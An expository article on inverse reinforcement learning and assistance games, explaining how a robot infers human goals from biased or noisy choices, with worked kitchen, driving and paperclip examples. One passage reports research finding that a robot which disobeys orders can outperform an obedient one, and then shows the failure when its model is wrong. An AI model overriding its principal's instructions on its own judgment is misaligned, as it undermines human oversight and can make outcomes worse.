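# When People's Suboptimal Choices Reveal Their Goals, and When They Beat a Rational Robot

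## How a robot infers a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that infers a person's goal from their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a stated goal and searches for behaviour that achieves it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave some of the first inverse methods, partly so that a machine could learn a skill from an expert. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

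To infer a person's goal from their behaviour, a robot needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of that link would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. The assumptions in common use are far simpler, and have the person choosing optimally or optimally with some random error. Real people are short-sighted, try things out, slow down to teach a learner, and misjudge odds. Some of the resulting choices look suboptimal but tell a watching robot more about the goal than the optimal choice would. In other cases, the person's own way of acting gets better results than a robot that optimises the goal it has inferred.

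### A kitchen with two possible goals

A person comes home hungry and either starts cooking or opens a packet of biscuits. Biscuits spoil the appetite, so a person who eats them skips dinner. Cooking produces a good dinner three times out of four, and otherwise the dinner burns. The person can therefore be in four situations, or *states*: hungry in the kitchen, fed with a good dinner, left with a burnt one, or full of biscuits.

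A *reward function* gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Suppose a good dinner is worth 4 and a burnt one 0. Biscuits are worth 2 to a person with a sweet tooth and −1 to a person who dislikes sweet things. The robot knows these values but not which kind of person it is watching, so it has two candidate reward functions, and "the goal" means the true one.

A *policy* specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Policies are compared by *expected reward*, the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Cooking has an expected reward of ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3. A *rational policy* maximizes expected total reward, given correct beliefs about the world. In this kitchen, the rational policy is to cook for every kind of person, because 3 is greater than both 2 and −1. Eating the biscuits is a *deviation*,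 a choice with less expected reward than the best available one, judged as if the person were acting alone.

The *planner* is the process, sound or biased, that turns a reward function into a policy. A short-sighted planner that counts only the next ten minutes gives cooking no value, so the person with the sweet tooth eats the biscuits while the other still cooks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write the planner's role as π = d(θ), where θ is the reward function (strictly, the parameters that fix it), d the planner and π the policy. They call a person irrational if the planner returns a suboptimal policy for at least one θ. By that standard the short-sighted planner is irrational, even though it works perfectly well for the person who dislikes sweets.

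The standard way to describe longer tasks, with many states and steps, is a Markov decision process. It specifies the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. For these tasks the literature uses Q(s, a; θ), the total reward a person with goal θ can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the kitchen example, Q is 3 for cooking under both goals, and either 2 or −1 for biscuits, depending on the goal.

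### From a choice to a belief

One choice seldom settles the goal. Ng and Russell called the trouble degeneracy: a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with it by having the robot keep a probability for every candidate instead of settling on one. The robot begins with a prior, P(θ). After it sees action a in state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

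P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

The robot's new belief in a goal, or posterior, is proportional to its prior belief in that goal times the probability of the observed action under that goal. Dividing by the sum of these products over all goals makes the beliefs add up to 1.

The last factor is where the model of the person enters. Under a model of perfect rationality, biscuits have probability zero for both kinds of person, and a robot with that model has no way to make sense of someone who eats them. The usual repair is the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

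P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ)), with the sum running over all available actions a′

With β = 1, a person with a sweet tooth eats the biscuits with probability e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27, and a person who dislikes sweets eats them with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e³) ≈ 0.02. Suppose the robot gives each goal a prior of one half and then sees the person open the packet. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives about 0.134 for the sweet tooth and 0.009 for the dislike, so the posterior for the sweet tooth is 0.134 / 0.143, or about 0.94. If the person had cooked instead, the robot's belief in a sweet tooth would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.43. If the prior for a sweet tooth had been only one in ten, seeing the packet opened would have raised it to 0.62.

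Biscuits are the worse choice under both goals, but the robot still learns a good deal from them because they are a small error under one goal and a large one under the other. This makes them an *informative deviation*. The robot's belief changes according to the ratio between the probabilities of the choice under the two goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if two goals make an action equally likely, the robot learns nothing that separates them.

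The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity, they always pick a best action.

| β | Chance of biscuits, sweet tooth | Chance of biscuits, dislikes sweets | Belief in sweet tooth after seeing biscuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
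| 3 | 0.05 | 0.000006 | 0.9999 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | undefined: it never happens |

As β grows the deviation becomes rarer, and each instance of it becomes stronger evidence. (Notation varies. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, divide by β instead of multiplying, so that in their paper a large β means a more random person.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential formula for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the ways such a person might choose, the formula assumes the least beyond that fact. Economists, as Rawat and Rust describe, derive the same formula by assuming that the person always optimises, but that each option also has a passing attraction the observer cannot see. For a one-step choice like the biscuits, the two derivations give identical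 probabilities but explain a deviation differently. Jeon and colleagues treat it as falling short of the best, while the economists treat it as the correct choice for someone who had a craving that evening. The formula therefore does not determine whether a deviation is a mistake, although people who use it to infer goals usually assume that it is.

Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model assumes that the person is not exploring and follows a fixed policy, which rules out anybody who is still learning. It is still safer than assuming strict optimality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference under strict optimality tolerates no error in the description of the person, while inference under the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

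### Counting losses and counting information

*Regret* is the reward lost by comparison with the best policy for the true goal. If V^π(θ) is the expected total reward of policy π, and V*(θ) that of the best policy, then

Regret(π; θ) = V*(θ) − V^π(θ)

A person with a sweet tooth who eats the biscuits has a regret of 3 − 2 = 1. When the choice is repeated, the losses add up, so eating the biscuits on thirty evenings gives a total regret of 30. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines regret as the sum over rounds of μ* − μ(aₜ), the average reward of the best option minus that of the option taken in round t.

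A robot that is unsure of the goal cannot calculate its own regret, but it can minimize its expected regret. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that must act on what it has already seen can do this by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acting optimally for the average.

*Mutual information* measures how much, on average, seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

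I(θ; a) = H(θ) − H(θ | a)

Here H is entropy, −Σ P(θ) log P(θ), and H(θ | a) is the average entropy that remains after the robot sees the action. Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. Two equally likely goals give one bit of uncertainty. With β = 1, seeing the person's choice on one evening removes only about 0.11 bits, because the person will probably cook whichever goal they have, so seeing them cook barely changes the robot's belief. A perfectly rational person's choice gives the robot 0 bits of information, while the short-sighted planner's choice gives it the full bit. This illustrates the finding that biased behaviour can reveal more than optimal behaviour.

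Chan, Critch and Dragan measure the information in the person's entire policy, whereas the 0.11 above is for a single action. A robot that knew the exact probability of biscuits, 0.27 or 0.02, would know the goal at once, but a robot that observes one evening at a time has to infer it gradually. The figure for the entire policy is the upper limit on how far any method of inference can improve on the prior.

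### Three things "outperform" can mean

So far the robot has only watched the person, but in an *assistance game* both act in the same world. Both receive the same reward, given by a reward function that only the person knows. The robot always aims to earn as much of that reward as possible, and it gets better at this as it learns the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined these games under the name in its title. The number of candidate goals can be enormous, as in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which describes an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

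With two agents, saying that one human policy outperforms another is ambiguous. It may mean that the policy earns more reward when the person acts alone, that it earns more for the person and robot together, or that it carries more information about the goal.

In the kitchen, a short-sighted person can earn less alone than a rational one but reveal more about the goal and earn more with the robot's help. Suppose the robot's only job is to decide whether to order a box of puddings the next morning, worth 4 to a person with a sweet tooth and −5 to a person who dislikes sweets. The two goals are equally likely, and the robot knows which planner the person uses. A rational person earns 3 alone and reveals nothing about the goal, so ordering has an expected value of −0.5. The robot orders nothing, and the pair earns 3. A short-sighted person earns 2 or 3 alone depending on the goal, 2.5 on average,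 and reveals the goal. The robot then orders puddings for the person with a sweet tooth and nothing for the person who dislikes sweets, so the pair averages 4.5. If the puddings were worth only 0.5 to the person with a sweet tooth, the robot could do less good by knowing the goal. The pair would then average 2.75, and the rational person would be the better partner.

Chan, Critch and Dragan note that the planner that earns the most reward is in general not the one that conveys the most information. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* shows that a person who does better alone does not always make for a better team with the robot. It also proves that the team cannot do well without communication. If the robot must find the best of N options with an error probability of at most f, the person's actions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which option is best. For 16 options and a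 10 per cent error rate, that is 2.6 bits. The team need never do worse than the person would alone, because the robot can match that performance by repeating the person's choices.

### Learning from a choice and copying it

Even with that floor, the robot should not always copy the choice from which it learns what a person wants. In the earlier example, the noisily rational person ate the biscuits, which left the robot 94 per cent sure that they had a sweet tooth. If the robot now has to provide supper, biscuits are worth about 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 1 ≈ 1.8 by its averaged reward function, and dinner is still worth 3, so it should cook. It should also order the puddings, which it would not have done before the person ate the biscuits.

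Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a simpler example. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee for itself.

A short-sighted error can therefore be both a real mistake and good evidence of the person's goal. Eating biscuits is a mistake if cooking would serve the person's goal better, and it is informative if the person is more likely to eat biscuits under one goal than under the other. Knocking over a glass on the way to the cupboard is also a mistake, but it is about as likely under either goal, so the robot learns nothing from it. When the short-sighted person who dislikes sweets cooks dinner, the choice is correct and fully reveals their goal.

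Milli and colleagues compare obedience with goal inference in a model where a person gives a robot orders, round after round, and the robot may disobey. If the robot has the right model of the person, acting on its best estimate of the goal earns at least as much in expectation as carrying out every order. The best robot obeys every order only when the person is perfectly rational. These results depend on the robot's model being right, and Milli and colleagues show that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can do worse than an obedient one. A robot can also do worse if it is wrong about the kitchen. If the oven has started to burn more than half the dinners and only the person knows it, cooking is worth less than 2. The biscuits were then the right choice for a person with a sweet tooth, and a robot that overrides that choice makes supper worse.

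## Why optimal behaviour can hide a goal that biased behaviour shows

In the kitchen example, only the short-sighted person's choice revealed the goal, because a short-sighted planner follows a different policy for each of the two goals, while a rational planner follows the same policy for both.

When two goals lead to the same policy, every sequence of actions is equally likely under both, so the ratio of the probabilities the robot assigns to them never changes from its prior, however long it watches. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that if a policy can't distinguish two reward functions, nothing computed from that policy can either.

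A planner therefore groups the candidate goals by the policy each one produces, and a robot can learn at most which group contains the true goal. The mutual information between goal and policy, I(θ; d(θ)), is the entropy of those groups and depends on how much the policy varies with the goal.

Optimal planners tend to produce the same policy for many different reward functions, because they use the rewards only to find the best action in each state. Doubling the gap between the best action and the others doesn't change the policy, and neither does reordering the worse actions. Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions have the same optimal policies exactly when, in each state, the same actions are best under both. A Boltzmann planner distinguishes more reward functions, because its choice probabilities depend on how far each action falls short of the best. Two reward functions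 share a Boltzmann policy only if all those shortfalls match.

A bias can also make people with different goals act the same way where rational planners would act differently. Someone who opens the biscuits every evening out of habit, whatever their goal, reveals nothing about it, and neither does someone who chooses at random. The mechanism therefore gives no general reason to expect irrational people's choices to reveal their goals, but it does mean we can't assume that rational people's choices reveal the most.

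### Two propositions

In Proposition 1 of *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues make this precise for planners that never randomise. For any number of states, there is a decision problem in which the rational policy carries no information about the goal, while some irrational planner's policy carries the maximum, log |Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of equally likely goals.

The proof is by construction, as a small example shows. A person passes through three rooms, each with a green button and a red one. Green pays θ, a whole number from 1 to 8, and red pays nothing. The rational person presses green in every room, whatever θ is. But there are 2³ = 8 ways to assign a button to each room, and there are 8 goals. An irrational planner can number the assignments and follow the fifth when θ is 5, for example. A robot that knows the numbering can then infer θ from the behaviour, gaining 3 bits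 of information, while the rational person's behaviour gives it none. No planner of this kind can convey more information about θ than the smaller of log |Θ| and |S| log |A|, where |Θ|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of goals, states and actions, because it has only |A| to the power |S| possible policies.

This planner is more like a secret code than any human failing. Averaged over the eight goals, it presses the worthless button half the time. Chan and colleagues call it contrived and offer Proposition 2 as the more realistic case.

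Proposition 2 is about the Boltzmann planner. There is one state and two actions. The first action pays θ, a whole number from 1 up to |Θ|, and the second pays nothing. The rational person always takes the first. The Boltzmann person takes it with probability

π(a₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

This probability rises with θ, so each value of θ gives a different policy, and the policy reveals the goal completely. A planner that never randomises has only two policies here, so its policy can convey at most one bit. The Boltzmann planner's policy can convey more because it is a probability, which can take infinitely many values.

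### One choice and the whole policy

Both propositions measure the information in a whole policy, but a single action from a noisy person carries far less. Suppose one action beats the other by 1, 2 or 3, with each gap equally likely. The robot already knows which action is better and has to work out the size of the gap.

| Reward gap | Optimal person picks the better action | Person with β = 1 picks it | Robot's belief after one better choice | Robot's belief after one worse choice |
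|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 2 | always | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 3 | always | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The optimal person's choices reveal nothing about the gap. The noisy person picks the better action at a different rate for each of the three possible gaps, so a robot that knew the rate would know the gap, a gain of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A single choice gives only about 0.05 bits on average. The person usually picks the better action, which barely shifts the robot's belief from one third for each gap. The worse action would shift it considerably, but the person picks it only about once in seven choices.

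Changing the amount of noise hardly helps. The three rates converge towards one half as β falls and towards one as β rises. The best value of β gives about 0.055 bits per choice.

Repeated choices help the robot, but slowly. Each choice gives 0.05 bits, so 31 choices could not supply the full 1.58 bits even if their information never overlapped, and in practice it overlaps a lot. After a hundred choices, the robot should expect a person with a gap of 1 to have chosen the worse option about 27 times, compared with 12 times for a gap of 2 and 5 times for a gap of 3. If it had to decide between gaps of 2 and 3 on that evidence, it would still be wrong 8 to 10 per cent of the time.

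The claim that Boltzmann behaviour is "arbitrarily more informative" than rational behaviour therefore applies to an observer who already knows the person's exact choice probabilities. For a robot with only a handful of observations, the advantage is small. Systematic biases can reveal more from so few observations. The short-sighted person in the kitchen revealed one full bit of information about their goal in a single evening, because the bias changed their choice under one goal but not under the other.

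Proposition 2 also assumes that the robot knows β. A choice rate of 0.88 fits a gap of 2 with β = 1 and a gap of 1 with β = 2 equally well. If the person makes many different choices, the robot can recover the ratios between the gaps but not their common scale. The ratios are often enough, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal more than noiseless comparisons do, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps at all.

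### When strength of preference matters

A robot that will face only the choice it has watched doesn't need to know the gap, because it should take the better action whether that action is better by 1 or by 3. In longer tasks too, all the goals that optimal behaviour can't distinguish lead to the same policy. A robot that only has to act well in the environment where it watched an optimal person can therefore copy that person and ignore the ambiguity.

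The gap starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose the robot can no longer take the better action directly. It can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that delivers the good outcome with probability 2/5 and otherwise gives a reward of −1. The gamble is worth −0.2 to a person with a gap of 1, 0.2 to a person with a gap of 2, and 0.6 to a person with a gap of 3. If the chance of success falls to 2/7, only the person with a gap of 3 should want it. In their Proposition 5, Chan and colleagues construct one such gamble for each possible θ. A robot that has to act well in all of them needs to know θ exactly, which it can learn from the Boltzmann person's policy in the original environment but not from the rational person's behaviour there.

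In that construction, the robot knows every reward except one number. Skalse and colleagues look at the case where it knows none of them. Boltzmann choices depend on what each action is worth on average, and many sets of rewards have the same averages. Suppose one dinner in four burns. Cooking is then worth 3 to someone who values a good dinner at 4 and a burnt one at 0, and also to someone who values them at 3.2 and 2.4. If biscuits are worth 2 to both people, they cook at the same rate. Now suppose a new oven burns two dinners in three. Cooking falls to 1.3 for the first person and 2.7 for the second, so the robot should open the biscuits for the first and cook for the second, but it cannot tell from their past behaviour which person it is helping. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly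 can make any choice optimal.

The strength of a preference also matters when doing better in one place means doing worse in another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) studies this for language models, which developers often train on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style on two. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even if the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always pick the model people would most prefer.

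Their argument is also relevant to Proposition 2. People almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100 per cent, so a Boltzmann model assigns the two improvements about the same importance. Noise measures how reliably a person tells two options apart, which is not always how much they care about the difference. In practice, preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, which is not enough to estimate a choice rate.

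To address this problem, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing the better answer. A model trained on these prices predicted unseen prices with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

### Strength from response times

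A person who strongly prefers one option also tends to choose it quickly, which gives the robot a second sign of strength without any extra questions. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in reward, with random jitter on the way. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold, b on one side or −b on the other. The model gives

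P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)) and mean decision time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

The first formula is the Boltzmann model again, with β = 2b. A cautious person has a high threshold, so they decide slowly and consistently. The second formula shows how decision times can reveal a difference that choices hide. Take two people with β = 1, one with a gap of 10 and the other with a gap of 20. Both pick the better option more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so their choices are practically identical, but the second person takes half as long on average.

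*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) compares mathematically how much choices and decision times reveal about preferences. As a preference gets stronger, the information in a choice falls quickly to zero because the choice hardly ever varies, while the information in the decision time falls much more slowly. The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A quick skip suggests dislike and a slow one near-indifference. In simulations built on three datasets of human choices, a system that used both choices and decision times made fewer errors in finding a person's favourite option than one that used choices alone. Decision times added little when preferences were weak.

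Response times can also supply the common scale that choices lack, which matters most when a robot has to serve several people at once. Suppose one person would gain 10 from an option and two others would each lose 1. The average gain is positive, but the option would lose a vote two to one. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider a crowd of anonymous people who may each answer only one question. Choices alone determine only the product of the threshold and the strength of preference. The researchers prove that an estimate that also uses response times converges to the crowd's true average preference, assuming everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that choices alone are not always enough for a system to adjust to a new kind of person,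 and that adding response times solves this problem.

Echenique and colleagues then tried their method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. They scored each estimate by its cosine similarity to the average preference, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The estimate with response times reached about 0.998, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. This improvement is consistent with the theory, but it is small. The test is also narrower than the theorem, because cosine similarity ignores scale, which response times are supposed to recover. In addition, the researchers calculated the average preference from estimates based on each person's choices.

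Other evidence on real response times is less favourable. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's decisions by speed and trains a model to reproduce both the ranking and the choices. With simulated response times, the method needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match ordinary training. With real times from 227 crowdworkers comparing answers from language models, it performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were contaminated because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and write justifications. Using agreement between the four people who judged each pair worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Four judgments of the same pair are a very small sample of a choice rate, so this result somewhat supports the idea that noise carries information about strength of preference.

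### Several people with different skills

Another person's mistakes can also limit how large a gap could be. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that wants to learn its professional drivers' goals and can also watch its test drivers and juniors. The robot sees one optimal expert and several weaker ones. It needs only an upper limit, ξ, on how much reward each weaker expert loses, not a model of anyone's bias.

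In their simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and the weaker expert takes A₂. The first choice shows that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂, and the second shows that the difference is at most ξ. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, setting ξ to 0.5 leaves 75 per cent of the reward pairs that the optimal expert's choice allowed, and setting it to 0.1 leaves 19 per cent. A weaker expert is therefore most useful when they act differently from the optimal expert and do nearly as well, and adds no information where the two act alike.

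The limit ξ has to come from somewhere. Poiani and colleagues derive it for a few cases in which the robot knows what kind of error the expert makes. One is an expert who discounts the future too heavily, with a factor γ′ in place of the true γ:

ξ = 2 |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

This formula is quite weak. With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, it gives 10, which is the most any policy could lose in such a problem, so the robot learns nothing from it. With γ′ = 0.89, it gives 1.8, which rules out larger losses. A robot that knew exactly how the expert planned could draw much stronger conclusions from the same behaviour.

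Poiani and colleagues tested the idea on a standard forest-management problem with 10 states and found that adding the weaker experts sharply reduced the largest possible gap for many of the actions. They calculated each ξ from the true reward function, which a robot would not have in practice. The robot also has to watch the extra experts long enough to learn their policies, and the data needed grows in proportion to the number of extra experts.

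### Eight biases in one equation

Neither the propositions nor the results on experts say how informative ordinary human biases are. To find out, Chan and colleagues simulated them. They started from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner uses to work out how much each state is worth:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

For each action, the planner adds the reward r of each possible next state s′ to the value of being there, discounted by γ, and weights that sum by the probability P of getting there. The value of the current state is the total of these weighted sums for the best action. The planner repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, then picks the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by altering one part of this equation.

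| Part altered | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| max | Boltzmann noise | Averages over the actions, with weights exp(β × value) |
| P | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales |
| r | Prospect bias | Counts a gain as log(1 + r) and a loss as −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
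| the sum r + γV | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ | Myopic discounting | Uses a smaller γ |
| number of repetitions | Myopic value iteration | Stops after h rounds and ignores everything later |
| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | Divides r + V by 1 + kV, which discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength, and for most biases, some value of that parameter makes the planner rational. The short-sighted person in the kitchen is an example of myopic value iteration.

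### Results in random problems and a small grid

The first test used 20 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action led to one of two random next states. Three of the states carried rewards, each of which could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 possible goals. The robot watched the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, with full knowledge of the bias and its strength. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, −log P(θ* | behaviour), where θ* is the true goal and a lower score is better. A robot that began with all the goals equally likely and learned nothing would score ln 64, or about 4.16 nats.

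Given enough steps, every bias except the prospect type had at least one setting that revealed the goal better than rational behaviour did. This advantage grew with the number of steps observed and was largest at 30, which fits the earlier point that noise reveals a goal slowly. Many other settings, particularly the extreme ones, did worse than rational behaviour.

At 30 steps, the optimist with ω = 3.16 revealed the goal best. Illusion of control came second, at a setting of n = 0.1, and Boltzmann noise came third, at β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading when n = 0.1. It fits powers above 1, because raising probabilities to such a power makes the likely outcome look certain. A power of 0.1 makes the possible outcomes look almost equally likely, so the informative person here greatly underestimated how predictable the world was.

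Chan and colleagues confirmed the differences with a statistical test, but they ran it on the best setting of each bias, which they had picked after seeing the results. The best of many settings tends to look good partly by luck. The test also had more than 800,000 degrees of freedom, because simulated behaviour is so easy to produce, and with that much data even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The results show that helpful settings exist, but not how common they are or whether real people's biases are close to them.

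The second test, on a five-by-five grid of ice, makes it easier to see why the biases helped. The person is trying to reach one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and pays a penalty of 10 for falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so one move in five goes sideways. The overall pattern of results was similar to the pattern in the random problems, and individual policies show three ways for a bias to separate goals:

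- When the larger reward is worth 4, the rational person detours round the hole to reach it, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, and so reveals that it is worth something.
- Beside a hole, the rational person backs away whichever reward is larger. The optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.
- A Boltzmann person behaves more rationally when both rewards are worth 4 than when both are worth 1, because mistakes then cost more. Their consistency reveals the size of the rewards.

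The optimist's case is perhaps the clearest. Caution makes the rational person do the same thing under both goals, and optimism removes the caution.

### Results in the driving task

The third test was a simulated driving task with continuous movement. The driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up speed. The four possible goals differed only in how much weight the driver put on speed. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again.

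| Measure | Planning 3 steps ahead | Planning 5 steps ahead | Planning 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained (nats) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Cosine similarity to true reward | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Normalised return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely goals, a robot that has learned nothing scores ln 4 ≈ 1.386. The robot's score for the driver with the longest horizon was close to this, so that driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. They merged between the two cars under all four goals. The drivers with shorter horizons also merged when they cared little about speed, but they left the road to overtake the car in front when they cared enough.

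The log losses match this description closely. If one of the four goals produces overtaking and the other three produce merging, the remaining uncertainty is ¾ ln 3, or 0.824, which is the log loss for a horizon of 5. If the goals split two and two, it is ln 2, or 0.693, close to the log loss of 0.690 for a horizon of 3. So the whole advantage of short-sightedness in this task seems to come from splitting four goals into two groups. The robot learned little more than roughly whether the driver cared a lot about speed.

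The last two rows come from a different method, which produces a single best estimate of the reward function. Normalised return is the reward that a car earns by optimising that estimate, on a scale where the best possible drive scores 1. The two shorter horizons again give better results than the horizon of 7, though the horizon of 5 gives a better drive than the horizon of 3 despite a less accurate estimate. Chan and colleagues started this method's search from the true reward to keep it from getting stuck on a poor answer, so these two rows show what could be learned from the behaviour more than what a robot would learn unaided. The comparison also lacks a fully rational driver, because nobody could compute the optimal drive exactly, so the driver with a horizon of 7 is only the least short-sighted of the three.

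Chan and colleagues used simulated people because they could not assign biases to real ones, or check the robot's answer against a real person's reward function, to which nobody has independent access. In all three tests the robot knew which bias the person had. Getting the strength of the bias slightly wrong often did little harm, but treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the robot worse off than ignoring the behaviour. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might even learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when teaching a robot by demonstration. They had not tried this with real people, and one reason for care is that the most informative thing the short-sighted driver did in the driving task was to leave the road.

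## Giving up reward in order to teach

The simulated people in those tests revealed their goals by accident, but a person who knows that a robot is watching can do so on purpose. In the kitchen example, the robot decides in the morning whether to order puddings. If a rational person with a sweet tooth ignores the robot, they cook, earn a reward of 3 and get no puddings. If they eat the biscuits instead, they earn only 2 that evening, but the robot orders the puddings, which are worth another 4, for a total of 6. The noisily rational model with β = 1 is enough to make the robot order puddings after seeing the person eat the biscuits, but not after seeing them cook.

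Eating the biscuits is still a deviation for a person acting alone, but in the assistance game it is the rational choice. A person who chooses actions partly for what they will teach the robot is *pedagogic*. Such a person can do better than a short-sighted one, who eats the biscuits whether or not the information is worth having. If the puddings were worth only 0.5, a short-sighted person with a sweet tooth would get 2.5, while a pedagogic one would cook and get 3.

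In general, teaching is worthwhile when the reward the person gives up now is smaller than the extra reward the robot will earn later because of what it has learned.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this condition with a game about making office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 represents the person's goal. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The person first makes two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. After seeing this choice, the robot makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends.

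If the person ignores the robot, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. The person therefore makes two staples if θ is below one half and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is never better than the best alternative, and it ties with the other two options only when θ is one half.

A robot that expects this behaviour learns only whether θ is below, above or equal to 0.5. After seeing two staples, it considers every value from 0 to 0.5 equally likely. The average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which it expects to be worth 67.5, instead of 50 of each, which are always worth 50. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because 90 of either kind would be worth only 45.

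This suits most people but not those near the middle. A person with θ = 0.49 would like the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, but by making two staples they get 90 staples, worth 45.9. Now let the person take the robot's reaction into account. For θ below one half, the totals are

Two staples, then 90 staples: 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

One of each, then 50 of each: 1 + 50 = 51

The totals are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, so the person should switch to making one of each at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By the same calculation for paperclips, they should switch from one of each to only paperclips at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554.

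| θ | Reward given up now by making one of each | Extra reward from the robot's turn | Net gain from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | −13 | −13.4 |
| 0.445 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 4.1 | 4.08 |
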